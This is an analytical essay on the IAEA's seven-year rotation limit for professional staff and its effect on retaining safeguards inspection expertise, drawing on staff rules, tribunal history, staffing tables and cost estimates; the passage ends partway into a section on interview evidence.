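# The IAEA's seven-year staff limit and the retention of safeguards expertise

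## The rules, purposes and history of the seven-year limit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that states do not use nuclear material or facilities for weapons. It keeps most of its professional staff for no longer than about seven years. This practice is usually called the rotation policy, though diplomats and officials often call it the "seven-year rule". Rotation here means that the employee leaves the IAEA, rather than moving to another post within it, as the word would mean in most organisations. A minority stay on at the discretion of the Director General, who heads the organisation.

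For much of the IAEA's work, the seven-year limit is an ordinary personnel matter. It is contentious when applied to nuclear inspectors, because their job takes years to learn and other states rely on them to notice when a government hides nuclear work. Supporters of the limit reply that nuclear technology changes and that an organisation of lifelong officials would lose touch with it.

### The IAEA and its inspectors

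States founded the IAEA in 1957, when governments feared the spread of nuclear weapons and hoped for large benefits from civilian nuclear science. *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012), a report for the UN system's external oversight body, the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), divides the agency's work into three fields: safeguards and verification, safety and security, and the promotion of nuclear science and technology. The IAEA had 158 member states in November 2012. They meet once a year as the General Conference, which approves the programme and budget. The Board of Governors, an executive body of 35 states, meets about five times a year, approves safeguards agreements and, with the Conference's consent, appoints the Director General. The Secretariat, the staff under the Director General, had about 2,500 people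 from more than 100 countries at the end of 2010. At the end of 2011, some 419 professionals worked in its Department of Safeguards.

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to verify that states keep nuclear material and facilities out of weapons programmes. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and the IAEA checks that the declaration is correct and complete. This means confirming that the declared uranium or plutonium is really in the store or the reactor, and looking for undeclared activities, which are nuclear work that the state had to report and did not. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, a study for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, treat both checks as the IAEA's right and duty, though they note that its authority here has met renewed challenges. An inspector's finding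 may lead the IAEA to report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its agreement.

Inspectors at a plant count and identify fuel items, measure nuclear material, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and check the seals and cameras used to monitor the material between visits. They also wipe the surfaces of equipment and buildings to collect samples, which laboratories test for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA introduced this method, called environmental sampling, as a safeguards measure in 1996 (Findlay, 2012, *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*). Analysts at headquarters compare the results with satellite images, remote monitoring data and the state's own reports.

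The IAEA runs a specialised training programme for new inspectors, but Rockwood and colleagues write that inspectors also need years of on-the-job experience before they are competent. They say the same of the analysts who interpret environmental swipe samples and of material balance analysts. Material balance analysts compare what entered a plant with what left it and what remains, and judge whether a gap in the figures is measurement error or missing material.

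The dispute over the seven-year limit is largely about the relative worth of two kinds of knowledge. The first, *current technical knowledge*, is what a specialist knows of the technology as it is now built and used. For example, an inspector at a conventional water-cooled reactor can count fuel assemblies and check each one against a list. A pebble bed reactor uses many small fuel pebbles without identification numbers, and some molten salt reactors use liquid fuel. Rockwood and colleagues point out that the IAEA will therefore have to treat both as bulk facilities, where inspectors measure quantities and cannot simply check off items. Someone who has recently worked with such a design has knowledge that a veteran of older plants may lack.

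*Inspection experience* is skill in verification and familiarity with particular states and facilities, which people gain mainly on the job. Part of it is legal and social. Rockwood and colleagues mention inspectors who did not know a facility's safety requirements, did not fully understand the legal constraints on the IAEA, or behaved combatively towards the operator. They add that such examples are few, but each involves something that a degree in nuclear engineering does not teach, namely what an inspector may ask for in a given plant and how to ask for it.

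A limit on service keeps the organisation's technical knowledge more current but leaves it with less inspection experience. A specialist's technical knowledge begins to date as soon as he or she leaves the laboratory or plant for Vienna, although training and visits to new facilities can slow the loss. Inspection experience grows with every year of service, and the organisation loses it when the person leaves, except for what it has preserved as institutional memory, the knowledge of past cases, decisions and methods.

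### One recruit's path through the contract system

A new safeguards inspector receives a fixed-term appointment. Rockwood and colleagues say the first contract lasts two or three years. Findlay says three, as does Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, in *Identifying the Right Skills and Expertise* (2010).

If her managers are satisfied with her performance, the IAEA extends her contract until she has served five years, when she is 40. Five years is a normal tour of service under the rules, and she has no guarantee of more. As an exception, the IAEA may then keep her for up to two more years. Findlay describes two extensions of two years each, from three years to five and from five to seven, but Rockwood and colleagues say extensions can be as short as one year. Either way, she knows from the start that each extension is a separate decision.

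At 42 she reaches the usual seven-year limit. Most people in her position go home or find other work. Findlay mentions a less regular way to stay, a short-term contract that her own government funds through a voluntary contribution. She will probably hope for a long-term appointment, which extends her service beyond the limit. The IAEA grants these for five years at a time and can renew them until retirement age, which was 62 for most staff in 2012. If she gets one at 42 and the IAEA renews it at 47, 52 and 57, she will have served for 27 years, compared with seven for a colleague who joined on the same day and did not get one.

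The IAEA's career system is unusual. Contracts elsewhere tend to become more secure gradually, but IAEA staff gain security, if at all, through a single decision made between their fifth and seventh years, just when an inspector has become fully useful. Zhang and Inomata note that this choice distinguishes the IAEA from some organisations with similar policies, where everyone covered by the limit must leave.

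### Who may stay

The Director General decides who receives a long-term appointment. The governing provision in 2012 was Staff Rule 3.03.1(C)(4), which Zhang and Inomata quote. Under it the Director General may make such an appointment where the IAEA needs "continuity in essential functions", or for other compelling reasons in the organisation's interest. Anyone who puts a case forward has to address three matters:

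- (a) whether the specific function attached to the person's post needs continuity;
- (b) whether the person's conduct and performance are of "the highest degree of excellence";
- (c) whether the person's technical qualifications and expertise will stay useful for the whole of the expected service.

The continuity test concerns the post, so an unremarkable inspector in an indispensable job could pass it. Good work is not enough to pass the performance test, which assesses the person. For the usefulness test, the IAEA has to forecast what the 42-year-old inspector's engineering will be worth when she is 47 or, if it expects to keep her until retirement, when she is 62.

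The rule can be used to argue either for keeping experienced inspectors or for replacing them with people whose technical knowledge is more current. Inspection experience counts under the continuity test, since a successor would need years to acquire it, while doubts about ageing technical knowledge fall under the usefulness test. The wording does not say which test takes priority. A manager could recommend an inspector because nobody else knows a certain country's enrichment plants so well, and a sceptic on the advisory panel could object under the same rule that she last worked in industry nine years ago.

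That panel, the Joint Advisory Panel on Professional Staff, meets twice a year to discuss each proposed long-term appointment and make a recommendation, and the Director General then decides. Zhang and Inomata report that about 20 to 25 people received approval after each meeting. In Findlay's slightly different account, a committee led by the Director General considers every case that falls under the seven-year limit with great care. Zhang and Inomata's description is closer to the text of the rule and probably the better guide to the formal procedure, but both accounts place the power with the Director General.

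Successive Directors General have also followed an informal guideline that no more than 40 per cent of staff should hold long-term appointments. In October 2011 the share was just under 40 per cent. Zhang and Inomata could find no written policy on the percentage. The guideline applies to the IAEA as a whole, and the share varies widely between departments, with Safeguards well above the average. Because the guideline limits the number of long-term appointments, the IAEA may be able to keep only one of two people who both meet all the criteria.

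### Whether a "seven-year rule" exists

Rockwood and colleagues describe a seven-year cap but say that "no such formal rule exists". Findlay writes that a Director General introduced the seven-year rule. Zhang and Inomata title their discussion "Mandatory staff rotation policy". These statements appear to contradict one another.

These accounts mostly describe different parts of one arrangement. As of 2012, the IAEA's Staff Regulations and Staff Rules limited fixed-term appointments in the professional category to a normal five years plus an exceptional two, for a total of seven. They did not require every professional to leave after seven years, because they also let the Director General extend an appointment for five years and then do so again. Rockwood and colleagues are therefore right if they mean that the rules set no absolute bar, but wrong if they mean that the limit was only a habit.

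The difference matters because a Director General could have kept many more inspectors without the member states amending the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, and even without removing the seven-year limit. The Director General already had the power to grant long-term appointments and was free to abandon an informal 40 per cent guideline. Findlay describes those who stay as "a small number of cases", which makes the exception sound rarer than it is. By his own figure, about a third of professional staff are on long-term contracts.

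### From the Statute to the staff rules

The policy's earliest source is Article VII.C of the Statute, which makes it a guiding principle that the IAEA's "permanent staff shall be kept to a minimum". Findlay explains that the IAEA saw itself from the beginning as a technical body, and believed that such a body needs a constant influx of new professionals to keep up with rapid technological advances.

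This was a deliberate departure from the model of the time. The United Nations had followed the League of Nations in building a largely permanent civil service, so that governments could not pressure officials by threatening their jobs. Findlay reports that the IAEA came to have the lowest percentage of permanent staff in the UN system. He dates this to 1998, but the study he cites, by Jönsson and Bolin, was published in 1988, so the finding must be at least a decade older than he says. The UN has since moved some way towards the IAEA's practice, partly because permanent posts made it hard to remove poor performers.

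Article VII.C does not specify a number of years. It would allow a limit of four years or of twelve, or a small permanent corps of inspectors alongside short-term scientists. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) shows how the principle first became a working rule. The IAEA footnoted each amended provision in that document, and Regulation 3.03, on appointments, has no footnote, which suggests that its wording dates from the Board's original approval in 1957.

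Regulation 3.03 softens the Statute by limiting the permanent staff to "the minimum compatible with the efficient operation of the Agency". A defender of long service could argue that if safeguards cannot run efficiently without veterans, the minimum includes them. The Regulation also provides for permanent appointments, temporary appointments, and fixed-term appointments of up to five years. A permanent appointment normally followed two years of probation, and the Director General chose who received one.

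The 1975 text sets no limit on a person's total service. It limits a single fixed-term appointment to five years, but the Director General could extend or renew it, and Regulation 3.03 sets no maximum number of renewals. An inspector could in principle have served twenty years on successive contracts. The Regulation does say that a fixed-term appointment carries no expectation of renewal or right to it, a provision that became important later when staff went to court.

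Under the same document, job security depended heavily on the type of contract. To end a permanent appointment, the Director General needed a ground from a list, such as the abolition of the post, ill health, unsatisfactory service or a failure of integrity, and had to give reasons when using the last of these grounds. A fixed-term appointment expired on its last day, and the IAEA did not have to give grounds, reasons or notice. Regulation 3.06 told the Director General to give "the fullest regard" to people already in service when filling vacancies, but without prejudice to recruiting fresh talent at all levels. The drafters evidently saw that these two aims conflicted and did not try to settle which should take priority.

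Findlay notes that by 2012 the term "permanent" had fallen out of favour and the IAEA spoke instead of long-term contracts. These run in five-year periods, so even staff who stay on need their contracts renewed.

### What the IAEA says the limit is for

In 2012 the Secretariat described the policy's effects in a paper for the Board of Governors, and Zhang and Inomata drew on that paper when they listed the policy's benefits. The first is that new staff bring recent experience from research institutes, laboratories and nuclear installations, with direct knowledge of developments in the field and of what member states need. The Secretariat also argued that turnover protects inspectors' professional standing, because an inspector whom plant engineers regard as technically out of date loses their respect and possibly some of their candour. Turnover is supposed to keep IAEA staff as well qualified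 as their national counterparts at all times.

The strength of this argument depends on the job. It is most persuasive for a specialist in a new reactor type or measuring technique. Recent plant experience also helps a material balance analyst, whose skill lies in telling ordinary error from diversion, but hardly anyone outside safeguards practises the core of that work. Findlay also questions the argument for the field as a whole, because nuclear science and engineering no longer count as cutting-edge, although he thinks the revival of interest in nuclear power was producing developments that the IAEA had to keep up with.

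The limit also benefits the institutions to which staff return, such as regulators and laboratories, because they regain an employee who has seen how the IAEA works from within. Scientists, technicians and administrators who have served in Vienna form an informal worldwide network, which Findlay calls the "alumni effect", a term taken from Jönsson and Bolin. Jönsson and Bolin even argued that this network strengthened the Secretariat in its dealings with the Board. Developing countries value the limit because frequent vacancies give their nationals more chances of a post, and a fixed end date makes those people more likely to return home, where nuclear specialists are few. These countries' support is a large part of why abolishing the limit would be politically difficult.

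Another purpose is flexibility. When member states ask for new kinds of work, the Secretariat can let some contracts lapse and recruit people with different skills, without abolishing posts or dismissing anyone. The policy may also help with underperformance, through a mechanism already visible in the Regulations of 1975. A manager must build a case to remove a weak permanent employee, but can wait for a fixed-term employee's contract to expire. Rockwood and colleagues also see the policy as a protection against staff who "retire in place" and block the promotion of others.

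Finally, vacancies allow the IAEA to appoint more women, more young people and more nationals of under-represented and developing states. Turnover changes the make-up of a staff only if the recruits differ from the people already there. Zhang and Inomata report that women held 24 per cent of established professional posts in 2011, up from 21 per cent five years earlier, and made up 23 per cent of that year's professional recruits. With recruitment like that, faster turnover would have left women's share almost unchanged.

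The benefits that Zhang and Inomata list are benefits of turnover in general. They don't explain why the limit is seven years, a number that has a different origin. Nobody in these documents claims that nuclear knowledge becomes outdated after seven years, or that an inspector's best work is done by then.

### How the courts came into it

IAEA staff take employment complaints to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears such cases for some fifty international organisations. They cannot sue the IAEA over a contract in the Austrian courts, as a local employee might. The rest of this account relies mainly on Findlay. In the 1990s several staff members whose contracts the IAEA had not extended complained to the Tribunal. Its judgments appeared to establish that after about seven years the employment relationship is so settled that the employer has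 a continuing obligation to the employee. The IAEA's lawyers took this as a precedent, and on their advice Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General from 1997 to 2009, introduced the seven-year limit.

Article VII.C requires the IAEA to keep its permanent staff small. If someone who serves for much longer than seven years acquires a claim to permanent employment, a manager who renews a contract once too often unintentionally adds to the permanent staff. The IAEA protects itself by ending employment before that point, or by openly deciding that a particular person should stay. On this account, seven years was a safety margin against legal claims, unrelated to the time needed to train an inspector or the rate at which technology changes.

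Rockwood and colleagues, relying partly on Findlay, give a similar account. They note that IAEA contracts tell staff to expect no extension beyond the contract's term. The Tribunal nevertheless found, they write, that regular extensions over around seven years did create such an expectation.

It is unclear how far this doctrine went. Neither Findlay nor Rockwood and colleagues name the judgments said to have set the seven-year threshold, and Findlay says only that they "appeared" to do so. He also wrongly says that being subject to the ILO Tribunal sets the IAEA apart from the UN's specialised agencies. Fauth (2011), a digest of the Tribunal's decisions by a lawyer in the field, published in *Semi-Annual Review*, lists the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the Food and Agriculture Organization among the bodies under the Tribunal.

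Fauth's digest also shows that the Tribunal does not ordinarily give staff a right to a permanent job. The Tribunal treats non-renewal as a matter for the organisation's discretion, but will set a decision aside for lack of authority, a breach of procedure, a mistake of fact or law, a failure to consider an essential fact, a plainly mistaken conclusion or an abuse of power. In one case the International Criminal Court told its spokesperson that he would have some months to improve his work, then gave notice after about six weeks that it would not extend his contract. He won 7,500 euros in material damages and 2,000 in moral damages, but the Tribunal did not reinstate him. Fauth explains that damages in such cases reflect a lost opportunity, since nobody can presume that the organisation would have renewed the contract if it had behaved properly.

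The strong version of the seven-year doctrine looks surprising given that practice. The 1990s judgments may have gone further for people with long service. Or they may have required only fair treatment and proper reasons, and the IAEA's lawyers may have preferred a clear cut-off to the risk of arguing each case. Either would explain ElBaradei's decision, but the second would mean that the IAEA had more room to keep experienced people than it believed. Findlay reports that the IAEA had relaxed the limit somewhat by 2012 because newer rulings seemed to place the threshold at eight years or more, which is consistent with a boundary that was never very firm.

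### How the limit reached the inspectors

Findlay writes that ElBaradei's rule merely formalised a situation that had long existed. That seems to be right for scientists, but Rockwood and colleagues say that the limit originally applied to scientific staff and that the IAEA in practice exempted safeguards inspectors from it. They attribute the exemption to the importance of long-term institutional memory and the considerable expense of recruiting and training inspectors. They cite *Jiang v. IAEA*, which the Tribunal decided in 1994 as Judgment 1312.

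For decades, then, the IAEA made the distinction its critics now want it to make, with one regime for people valued mainly for current technical knowledge and another for people valued mainly for inspection experience. Rockwood and colleagues say the IAEA began applying the seven-year limit throughout its ranks, inspectors included, only in the ten years or so before their report. That puts the change in the last years of ElBaradei's tenure or the first years of his successor's. The high proportion of long-term appointments in the Department of Safeguards in 2011 fits a recent change, because many veterans of the earlier practice would still have been in post, but generous use of the continuity test would produce the same pattern.

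Rockwood and colleagues do not say why the exemption ended, but the legal argument for the limit offers a plausible explanation. While the case for turnover rested on fresh technical knowledge, there was good reason to treat inspectors differently. But if long service creates a claim to permanent employment, it does so for inspectors as much as for chemists. Once fear of litigation was driving the limit, an informal exemption for the department with the longest-serving staff would have looked like the largest legal risk.

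Staff did contest the policy. Judgment 2702, from the Tribunal's 104th session in the late 2000s, concerned the IAEA, and Fauth records its subject as "Tenure policy" and its outcome as dismissed. His entry gives no facts or reasoning, so it does not establish that the Tribunal approved the seven-year limit, let alone its use for inspectors. Fauth marks seven other dismissals from that session as matters of receivability, meaning that the Tribunal declined to hear the complaint, for instance because it came too late. He does not mark Judgment 2702 that way, which suggests that this complaint failed on its substance.

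An inspector who had joined under the old exemption might also have argued that long service was an acquired right, which the IAEA could not take away. Fauth describes the test that the Tribunal applied to such an argument in a different case, in which staff of an intergovernmental olive oil council objected to a lower retirement age. Under that test, the change must upset the balance of the contract by altering a fundamental term that led the employee to accept the post or stay in it. An informal practice would be a weak basis for that claim, particularly when the contract told the employee to expect no extension.

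### The limit since 2019

The Staff Rule quoted above uses the 2012 wording, and Rockwood and colleagues described the contract steps in 2019. The IAEA still tells applicants in recent vacancy notices that appointments are subject to its rotation policy, which confirms that the limit remains in force. The notices do not show whether the Secretariat has since reworded the three tests for a long-term appointment, or whether the present Director General follows the 40 per cent guideline that his predecessors observed. Because the guideline was never written down, he could drop it without amending any rule.

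## What the staffing and cost figures show

The seven-year limit can reduce the IAEA's inspection experience only if it forces experienced inspectors to leave. According to Zhang and Inomata, 54 per cent of the Department of Safeguards' 419 professionals held long-term appointments in 2011, which ran past the limit. The share for the IAEA as a whole was 39.5 per cent. Safeguards employed a little under half of the professional staff but had about six in ten of the long-term appointments.

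The external auditor, reporting on the IAEA's accounts for 2011, put the Safeguards share at 57 per cent. The two counts differ by about 14 people and were made only weeks apart, so they probably cover slightly different groups of staff. The auditor attributed the high share to the department's need to recruit and keep highly specialised people. The share was 18 per cent in Nuclear Energy and 21 per cent in both Nuclear Sciences and Applications and Nuclear Safety and Security. The Secretariat justified these low shares by citing the need for the most recent skills, but the auditor was not convinced, since continuing training can also keep skills up to date. In Safeguards, part of the old exemption for inspectors had survived as individual exceptions.

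A long-term share of 54 per cent does not measure a new inspector's chance of staying, because long-term staff each occupy a post for many years and so accumulate. A department of stable size would reach that share by keeping about two in five of the people who arrive at the limit if those it kept served another twenty years on average, or about four in five if they served only ten. The published figures do not include length of service, so either could be true of Safeguards.

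### Who left in 2011

According to Zhang and Inomata, about 9 per cent of the IAEA's professional staff left in 2011. Retirement accounted for 5.1 per cent, the expiry of a contract for 2.1 per cent and resignation for 1.5 per cent. On a staff of about 940, that is roughly 48 retirements, 20 expiries and 14 resignations. They conclude that fewer than 34 people left because of rotation. They evidently added the resignations to the expiries, which allows for people who resigned because they expected their contracts to end.

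The Director General was meanwhile approving 20 to 25 long-term appointments after each panel meeting, or 40 to 50 a year. Zhang and Inomata do not say whether these include renewals for people who already had such an appointment. Only first-time approvals can be compared directly with expiries.

Most of the 40 to 50 long-term approvals a year appear to have been first-time approvals. About 370 professionals held long-term appointments, which last at most five years, so keeping that many in post would have taken at least 74 approvals a year if renewals were counted. With renewals included, 40 to 50 approvals a year could have sustained only 200 to 250 long-term staff. The same number of new appointments, however, would roughly replace the 48 people who retired, which is consistent with the auditor's finding that the long-term share had barely changed since 2009. The inference would be weaker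 if many veterans still held old permanent appointments, which needed no renewal.

On this reading, the IAEA kept 40 to 50 people in a year when 20 to 34 left because of the limit. So more than half of those who came up for a decision stayed, perhaps as many as 70 per cent.

The IAEA's auditor counted 453 professionals who left between 2000 and 2010 with less than five years in the UN pension fund, about 41 a year. A seven-year limit does not force anyone out that early, but the auditor discussed these departures as a consequence of the rotation policy. Some people may have taken a good job when it came up because they knew they would have to leave Vienna eventually. Others may have had a short contract or disliked the work. This average is higher than the roughly 34 contract expiries and resignations in 2011 combined, so the auditor's count may also include staff on temporary contracts.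 If so many people leave in their first five years, abolishing the limit would not by itself give the IAEA a long-serving workforce.

### Departures and vacancies up to 2025

The table combines figures from the 2011, 2021 and 2025 editions of the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat*. The figures cover regular professional posts in the whole organisation. The Director General reports to the member states on staffing every two years, so the next edition should appear in 2027.

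| | June 2011 | June 2021 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular professional posts | 1,143 | 1,368 | 1,335 |
| Vacant posts | 201 (18%) | 153 (11%) | 199 (15%) |
| Professionals in post | 950 | 1,215 | 1,136 |
| Departures in the previous two years | 165 | 179 | 249 |
| Appointments in the previous two years | 333 | 209 | 175 |
| Departures forecast for the next seven years | 307 | 317 | 360 |

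The 333 appointments in the 2011 column include 92 people who were already working for the IAEA on temporary contracts.

Vacancies rose from 144 of 1,334 posts in June 2023 to 199 of 1,335 two years later. The IAEA's Secretariat attributes the increase to budget constraints, which led it to delay recruitment for some positions. The delays explain why posts stayed empty, but not why 249 people left over the same period, compared with 179 in the two years to June 2021. If departures had stayed at 179, the 175 appointments would have replaced almost all of them.

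Retirement probably accounts for no more than a third of the 249 departures. In 2021 the IAEA expected 283 retirements over seven years, or about 40 a year. If that forecast was roughly right, about 85 people a year left for other reasons between 2023 and 2025. That is about 7 per cent of staff a year, twice Zhang and Inomata's ceiling of 3.6 per cent for 2011. The Secretariat does not divide the 249 into expired contracts, resignations and other causes, so the seven-year limit's contribution to the increase is unknown.

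The seven-year limit makes a hiring freeze more damaging to expertise. Fixed-term contracts run out whether or not the IAEA can afford to replace the staff who leave, so the knowledge it loses depends on whose contracts happen to end during the freeze.

Someone may still be doing the work of a vacant post. The IAEA's auditor found in 2011 that some posts had stayed empty for years because the Secretariat used the money for consultants. By the IAEA's count, the number of consultants rose from 248 to 280 between June 2023 and June 2025, while vacancies rose by 55. The 2025 vacancy rate was not unusual. It was higher in 2011, and in June 2019 it was 13 per cent, with 178 of 1,347 posts empty.

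### Why the seven-year forecast is too low

In June 2025 the IAEA expected 360 of its 1,136 professionals to leave within seven years, 277 because they would reach retirement age and 83 because they already held a final fixed-term contract. That is 51 departures a year, compared with an actual rate of about 125 a year over the previous two years.

The forecast is low because it omits most of the people the limit will affect. An inspector who joined in 2024 on a three-year contract is not among the 83, because her contract may still be extended, but she will reach seven years of service in 2031, within the forecast period. Nearly everyone else without a long-term appointment will also reach seven years within that period, because hardly any of them can have served longer than that already. If the long-term share in 2025 was still close to 40 per cent, about 680 people were in this position,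 and the 83 were only one in eight of them. The others will each have to get a long-term appointment or leave by 2032.

The 2011 edition disclosed more about this. The IAEA then expected 307 people to leave through retirement or rotation, and separately listed 555 staff whose contracts were not final. It predicted it would issue 550 vacancy notices over seven years if rotation continued at the same rate. Zhang and Inomata took this to mean that 550 of the 950 professionals would leave, but some of the notices would have been for the 201 posts already empty. Even so, 550 gives a better idea of the recruitment ahead than 307. The 2021 and 2025 editions contain no such estimate. The 2021 forecast was 317 departures in seven years, but 249 people left in the two years from June 2023.

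The 83 final contracts still give a minimum, and the corresponding number in 2021 was 34. If these are the exceptional two-year extensions at the end of a seven-year tour, the 83 staff will leave at about 40 a year, twice the number of contracts that expired in 2011. The increase could mean that the IAEA has become stricter about the limit, or that a large group of recruits is reaching it together.

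The only forecast the IAEA publishes for the Department of Safeguards covers retirements. Of the 78 professionals who will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, 30 work in Safeguards. The equivalent numbers were 31 of 92 in 2021 and 21 of 95 in 2011. The 30 nearing retirement are likely to include some of the department's longest-serving inspectors and analysts. Changing the seven-year limit would affect whether the IAEA has people with ten or fifteen years' service ready to replace them, but it would not prevent their retirement.

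### Filling the posts

Recruitment was slow in the years for which figures exist, though it was getting faster. Zhang and Inomata report that in 2008 the Secretariat took an average of 18 weeks to draft a vacancy notice and another 45 weeks from the advertisement to an approved appointment. By 2011 it had cut these times to 15 and 23 weeks, or almost nine months in all. Its targets were five and 18 weeks. Zhang and Inomata also write that the second stage took more than 50 weeks in 2009, but their table gives 38.5 weeks, which agrees with the 268 calendar days the IAEA reported at the time. None of these figures includes the time a successful candidate needs to give notice and move to Vienna.

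If each holder of a post serves seven years and managers start a nine-month search only once the post is empty, it is vacant for more than 9 per cent of the time. Managers can start earlier because they know years ahead when a fixed-term contract will end, whereas a resignation is harder to plan for. Uncertainty about who will get a long-term appointment may remove some of this advantage, since a manager can hardly advertise a post while its holder still hopes to keep it.

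The limit has not left the IAEA short of applicants, but suitable candidates are much rarer. Professional vacancies attracted an average of 142 applications in the two years to June 2025, up from 97 in the two years to June 2021. In the later period, the IAEA received 8,157 applications from nationals of unrepresented and under-represented states and recommended 131 of these applicants (1.6 per cent) for appointment. The averages cover all professional staff, including lawyers and accountants as well as inspectors, so they cannot be used to determine whether the limit deters experienced mid-career enrichment engineers from applying.

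Turnover has helped the IAEA change the makeup of its staff, which is one of the benefits claimed for the limit. Between June 2023 and June 2025 the IAEA gave 148 of its 175 appointments to women, who had made up fewer than a quarter of its recruits in 2011. Women now make up 51.3 per cent of professional staff, on a broader count that includes temporary staff and posts funded by voluntary contributions. Nationals of developing countries received 46 per cent of the appointments, and their share of the staff rose from 32.4 to 34.9 per cent. Retirements alone would have created perhaps a third as many openings, so these changes would have taken much longer.

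### The share of staff still learning

The limit also affects how many inspectors are still learning the job at any given time. Rockwood and colleagues say only that inspectors need years of experience on the job, but suppose that full competence takes two years and that staff are spread evenly over their years of service. Under a seven-year limit with no exceptions, people in their first two years would make up 2/7 of the staff, or 29 per cent.

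With 54 per cent of the department on long-term appointments, all the staff still learning are among the other 46 per cent. They make up 0.46 × 2/7, or 13 per cent, of the whole department. In a department of 419 professionals, that is 55 people, compared with 120 if everyone left after seven years. If everyone stayed for 27 years, as someone recruited at 35 could have done under the 2012 retirement age, the share would be 2/27, or 7 per cent. By this measure, the exceptions to the seven-year limit already provide most of the benefit of a career service.

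The result depends heavily on how long staff take to become competent. If it takes three years, 43 per cent of staff are still learning under the strict limit and 20 per cent under the mixed system. If it takes one year, the shares are 14 and 7 per cent.

Recruitment figures provide a rough check on the method. With 39.5 per cent on long-term appointments, the formula predicts that 17 per cent of the IAEA's professionals are in their first two years. The IAEA made 209 appointments in the two years to June 2021, equal to 17 per cent of the staff at the end of that period. The match is partly luck, because some appointees will have already left and others will have previously worked for the IAEA on temporary contracts.

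The same check for June 2025 gives 15 per cent. The share of newcomers fell because the IAEA was delaying recruitment while people continued to leave, and its total experience had probably not grown. A low share of newcomers is therefore a good sign only when the organisation is also filling its posts.

### The Secretariat's cost estimate

The Secretariat calculated in 2012 that rotating staff saves money. It compared the cost of filling a post for 14 years with one person to the cost of filling it with two people for seven years each. Zhang and Inomata report that the second recruit adds 74,000 euros in costs but saves 150,000 euros, a net saving of 76,000 euros.

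Zhang and Inomata give the two totals but don't list what went into them. The extra costs presumably include advertising the post again, sending one employee home and moving another to Vienna. The savings probably come mainly from pay, since a newcomer starts lower on the salary scale than someone with seven years' service. A total of 150,000 euros over the second seven years is about 21,000 euros a year.

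A newcomer's lower output could cancel the saving of 76,000 euros that the Secretariat estimated. The IAEA's auditor noted that consultants cost about 8 million euros in 2010, roughly a tenth of what the IAEA paid in professional salaries, so those salaries came to about 80 million euros. Divided among the 936 professionals whom Zhang and Inomata count for that year, this is about 85,000 euros each, or 7,100 a month. If a month of an employee's work is worth a month's pay, the saving would disappear after the loss of just under 11 months' worth of output.

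A more recent IAEA vacancy notice lists a starting salary of 64,121 dollars plus a post adjustment of 38,344 dollars, an allowance for the cost of living in Vienna. Together these come to about 8,500 dollars a month. At this pay, and treating a dollar as roughly equal to a euro, the saving would disappear after about nine months. The comparison is loose because pay rises since 2012 would also have increased the saving.

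The IAEA could easily lose that much output while a new inspector learns the job. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, a vacancy notice for recruits due to start training in 2026, new inspectors spend their first six months on a structured course. If an inspector produces nothing during the course, then starts at half the normal output and improves steadily to full output at the end of the second year, the IAEA loses six months of output during the course and another four and a half afterwards. Those ten and a half months are worth about 75,000 euros, almost exactly the Secretariat's saving.

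Whether rotation saves money depends on how quickly recruits become fully competent. If they work at half output from the first day and reach full competence after two years, the IAEA loses six months of work and keeps about 33,000 euros of the saving. If they take the same course at the start and need three years to reach competence, the IAEA loses 13.5 months of work and rotation costs about 20,000 euros more than keeping one person. The original estimate may be about right for a scientist who arrives with all the necessary skills.

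This calculation may count newcomers' training time twice. The extra cost of 74,000 euros equals more than ten months' pay, so the Secretariat may already have included that time. If so, some or all of the saving remains. The IAEA's budget for formal courses was only 0.63 per cent of staff costs in 2010, which suggests that most of the cost of learning is the salaries of people who are not yet fully productive and the time of colleagues who help them.

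While a post is empty and the IAEA is looking for a successor, it loses the work but saves the salary, so if a month's work is valued at a month's pay, the vacancy adds no net cost. The accounts do not include the visits that nobody makes or that tired colleagues rush.

The IAEA's auditor identified another cost of turnover, which falls mainly on staff. People who leave the UN pension fund before completing five years get back only their own contributions, and the fund keeps the employer's. For the 453 people who left early between 2000 and 2010, the employer's contributions came to 14 million euros, or about 31,000 euros each. The IAEA would have paid these contributions anyway, but it spent an average of 1.27 million euros a year on a benefit that these employees never received, which cannot have helped it compete for recruits. The auditor suggested a separate provident fund that would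 let short-serving staff keep the money.

Cost is a poor reason either to keep the limit or to abolish it. Even at face value, the Secretariat's saving is only about 6 per cent of one professional's pay over 14 years. With 20 replacements a year, the IAEA would save about 1.5 million euros annually, less than 2 per cent of its professional salaries in 2010. A missed sign of undeclared activities, or an inspector who did not understand a new type of plant, could do far more harm than that saving is worth.

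### Who left and what they knew

The contracts of roughly 20 people expired in 2011, but that count does not show how much expertise the IAEA lost. They might have been reactor engineers whose technical knowledge was out of date and whom the IAEA replaced within weeks, or they might have included the only analyst who understood the measurement history of a particular reprocessing plant. The staffing reports also do not separate inspectors from the other professionals in the Department of Safeguards, or record how long the leavers had served or who took over their work.

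The learning share has a similar weakness, because it counts an inspector in her third year the same as one in her twentieth. That may be adequate for routine checks of declared fuel. It is less adequate when a state's current account conflicts with what its officials told the IAEA twelve years earlier, because under a limit without exceptions, no inspector from that time would still be on the staff, even if every current employee were fully trained.

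The loss from expiring contracts also depends on which inspectors the Director General keeps. It is smaller than the headcount suggests if he keeps the best ones, but may be larger if he keeps those whom managers happen to favour. Zhang and Inomata heard of a case in which the ceiling on long-term appointments forced a choice between two equally competent people, which would appear in the statistics as one expiry and one approval.

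## What officials, reviewers and former staff report

Evidence of what departing inspectors knew and how badly their colleagues missed them comes from people who have worked under the seven-year limit, administered it or paid for it, not from the staffing figures. Nearly all of these people have an interest in the answer, because staff may lose their jobs under the limit and some governments gain vacancies for their nationals.

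### Whose views these are

The widest range of views comes from Zhang and Inomata, who in 2012 interviewed the Director General, five of his six deputies and officials at all levels. They also met the president of the Staff Council and eight of its members, and invited staff to complete an online survey with 62 multiple-choice questions and one open question. They were outside reviewers, so they had no jobs in Vienna to protect. They approached 22 member states, but only a few were available, including China, Egypt, India, South Korea and South Africa.

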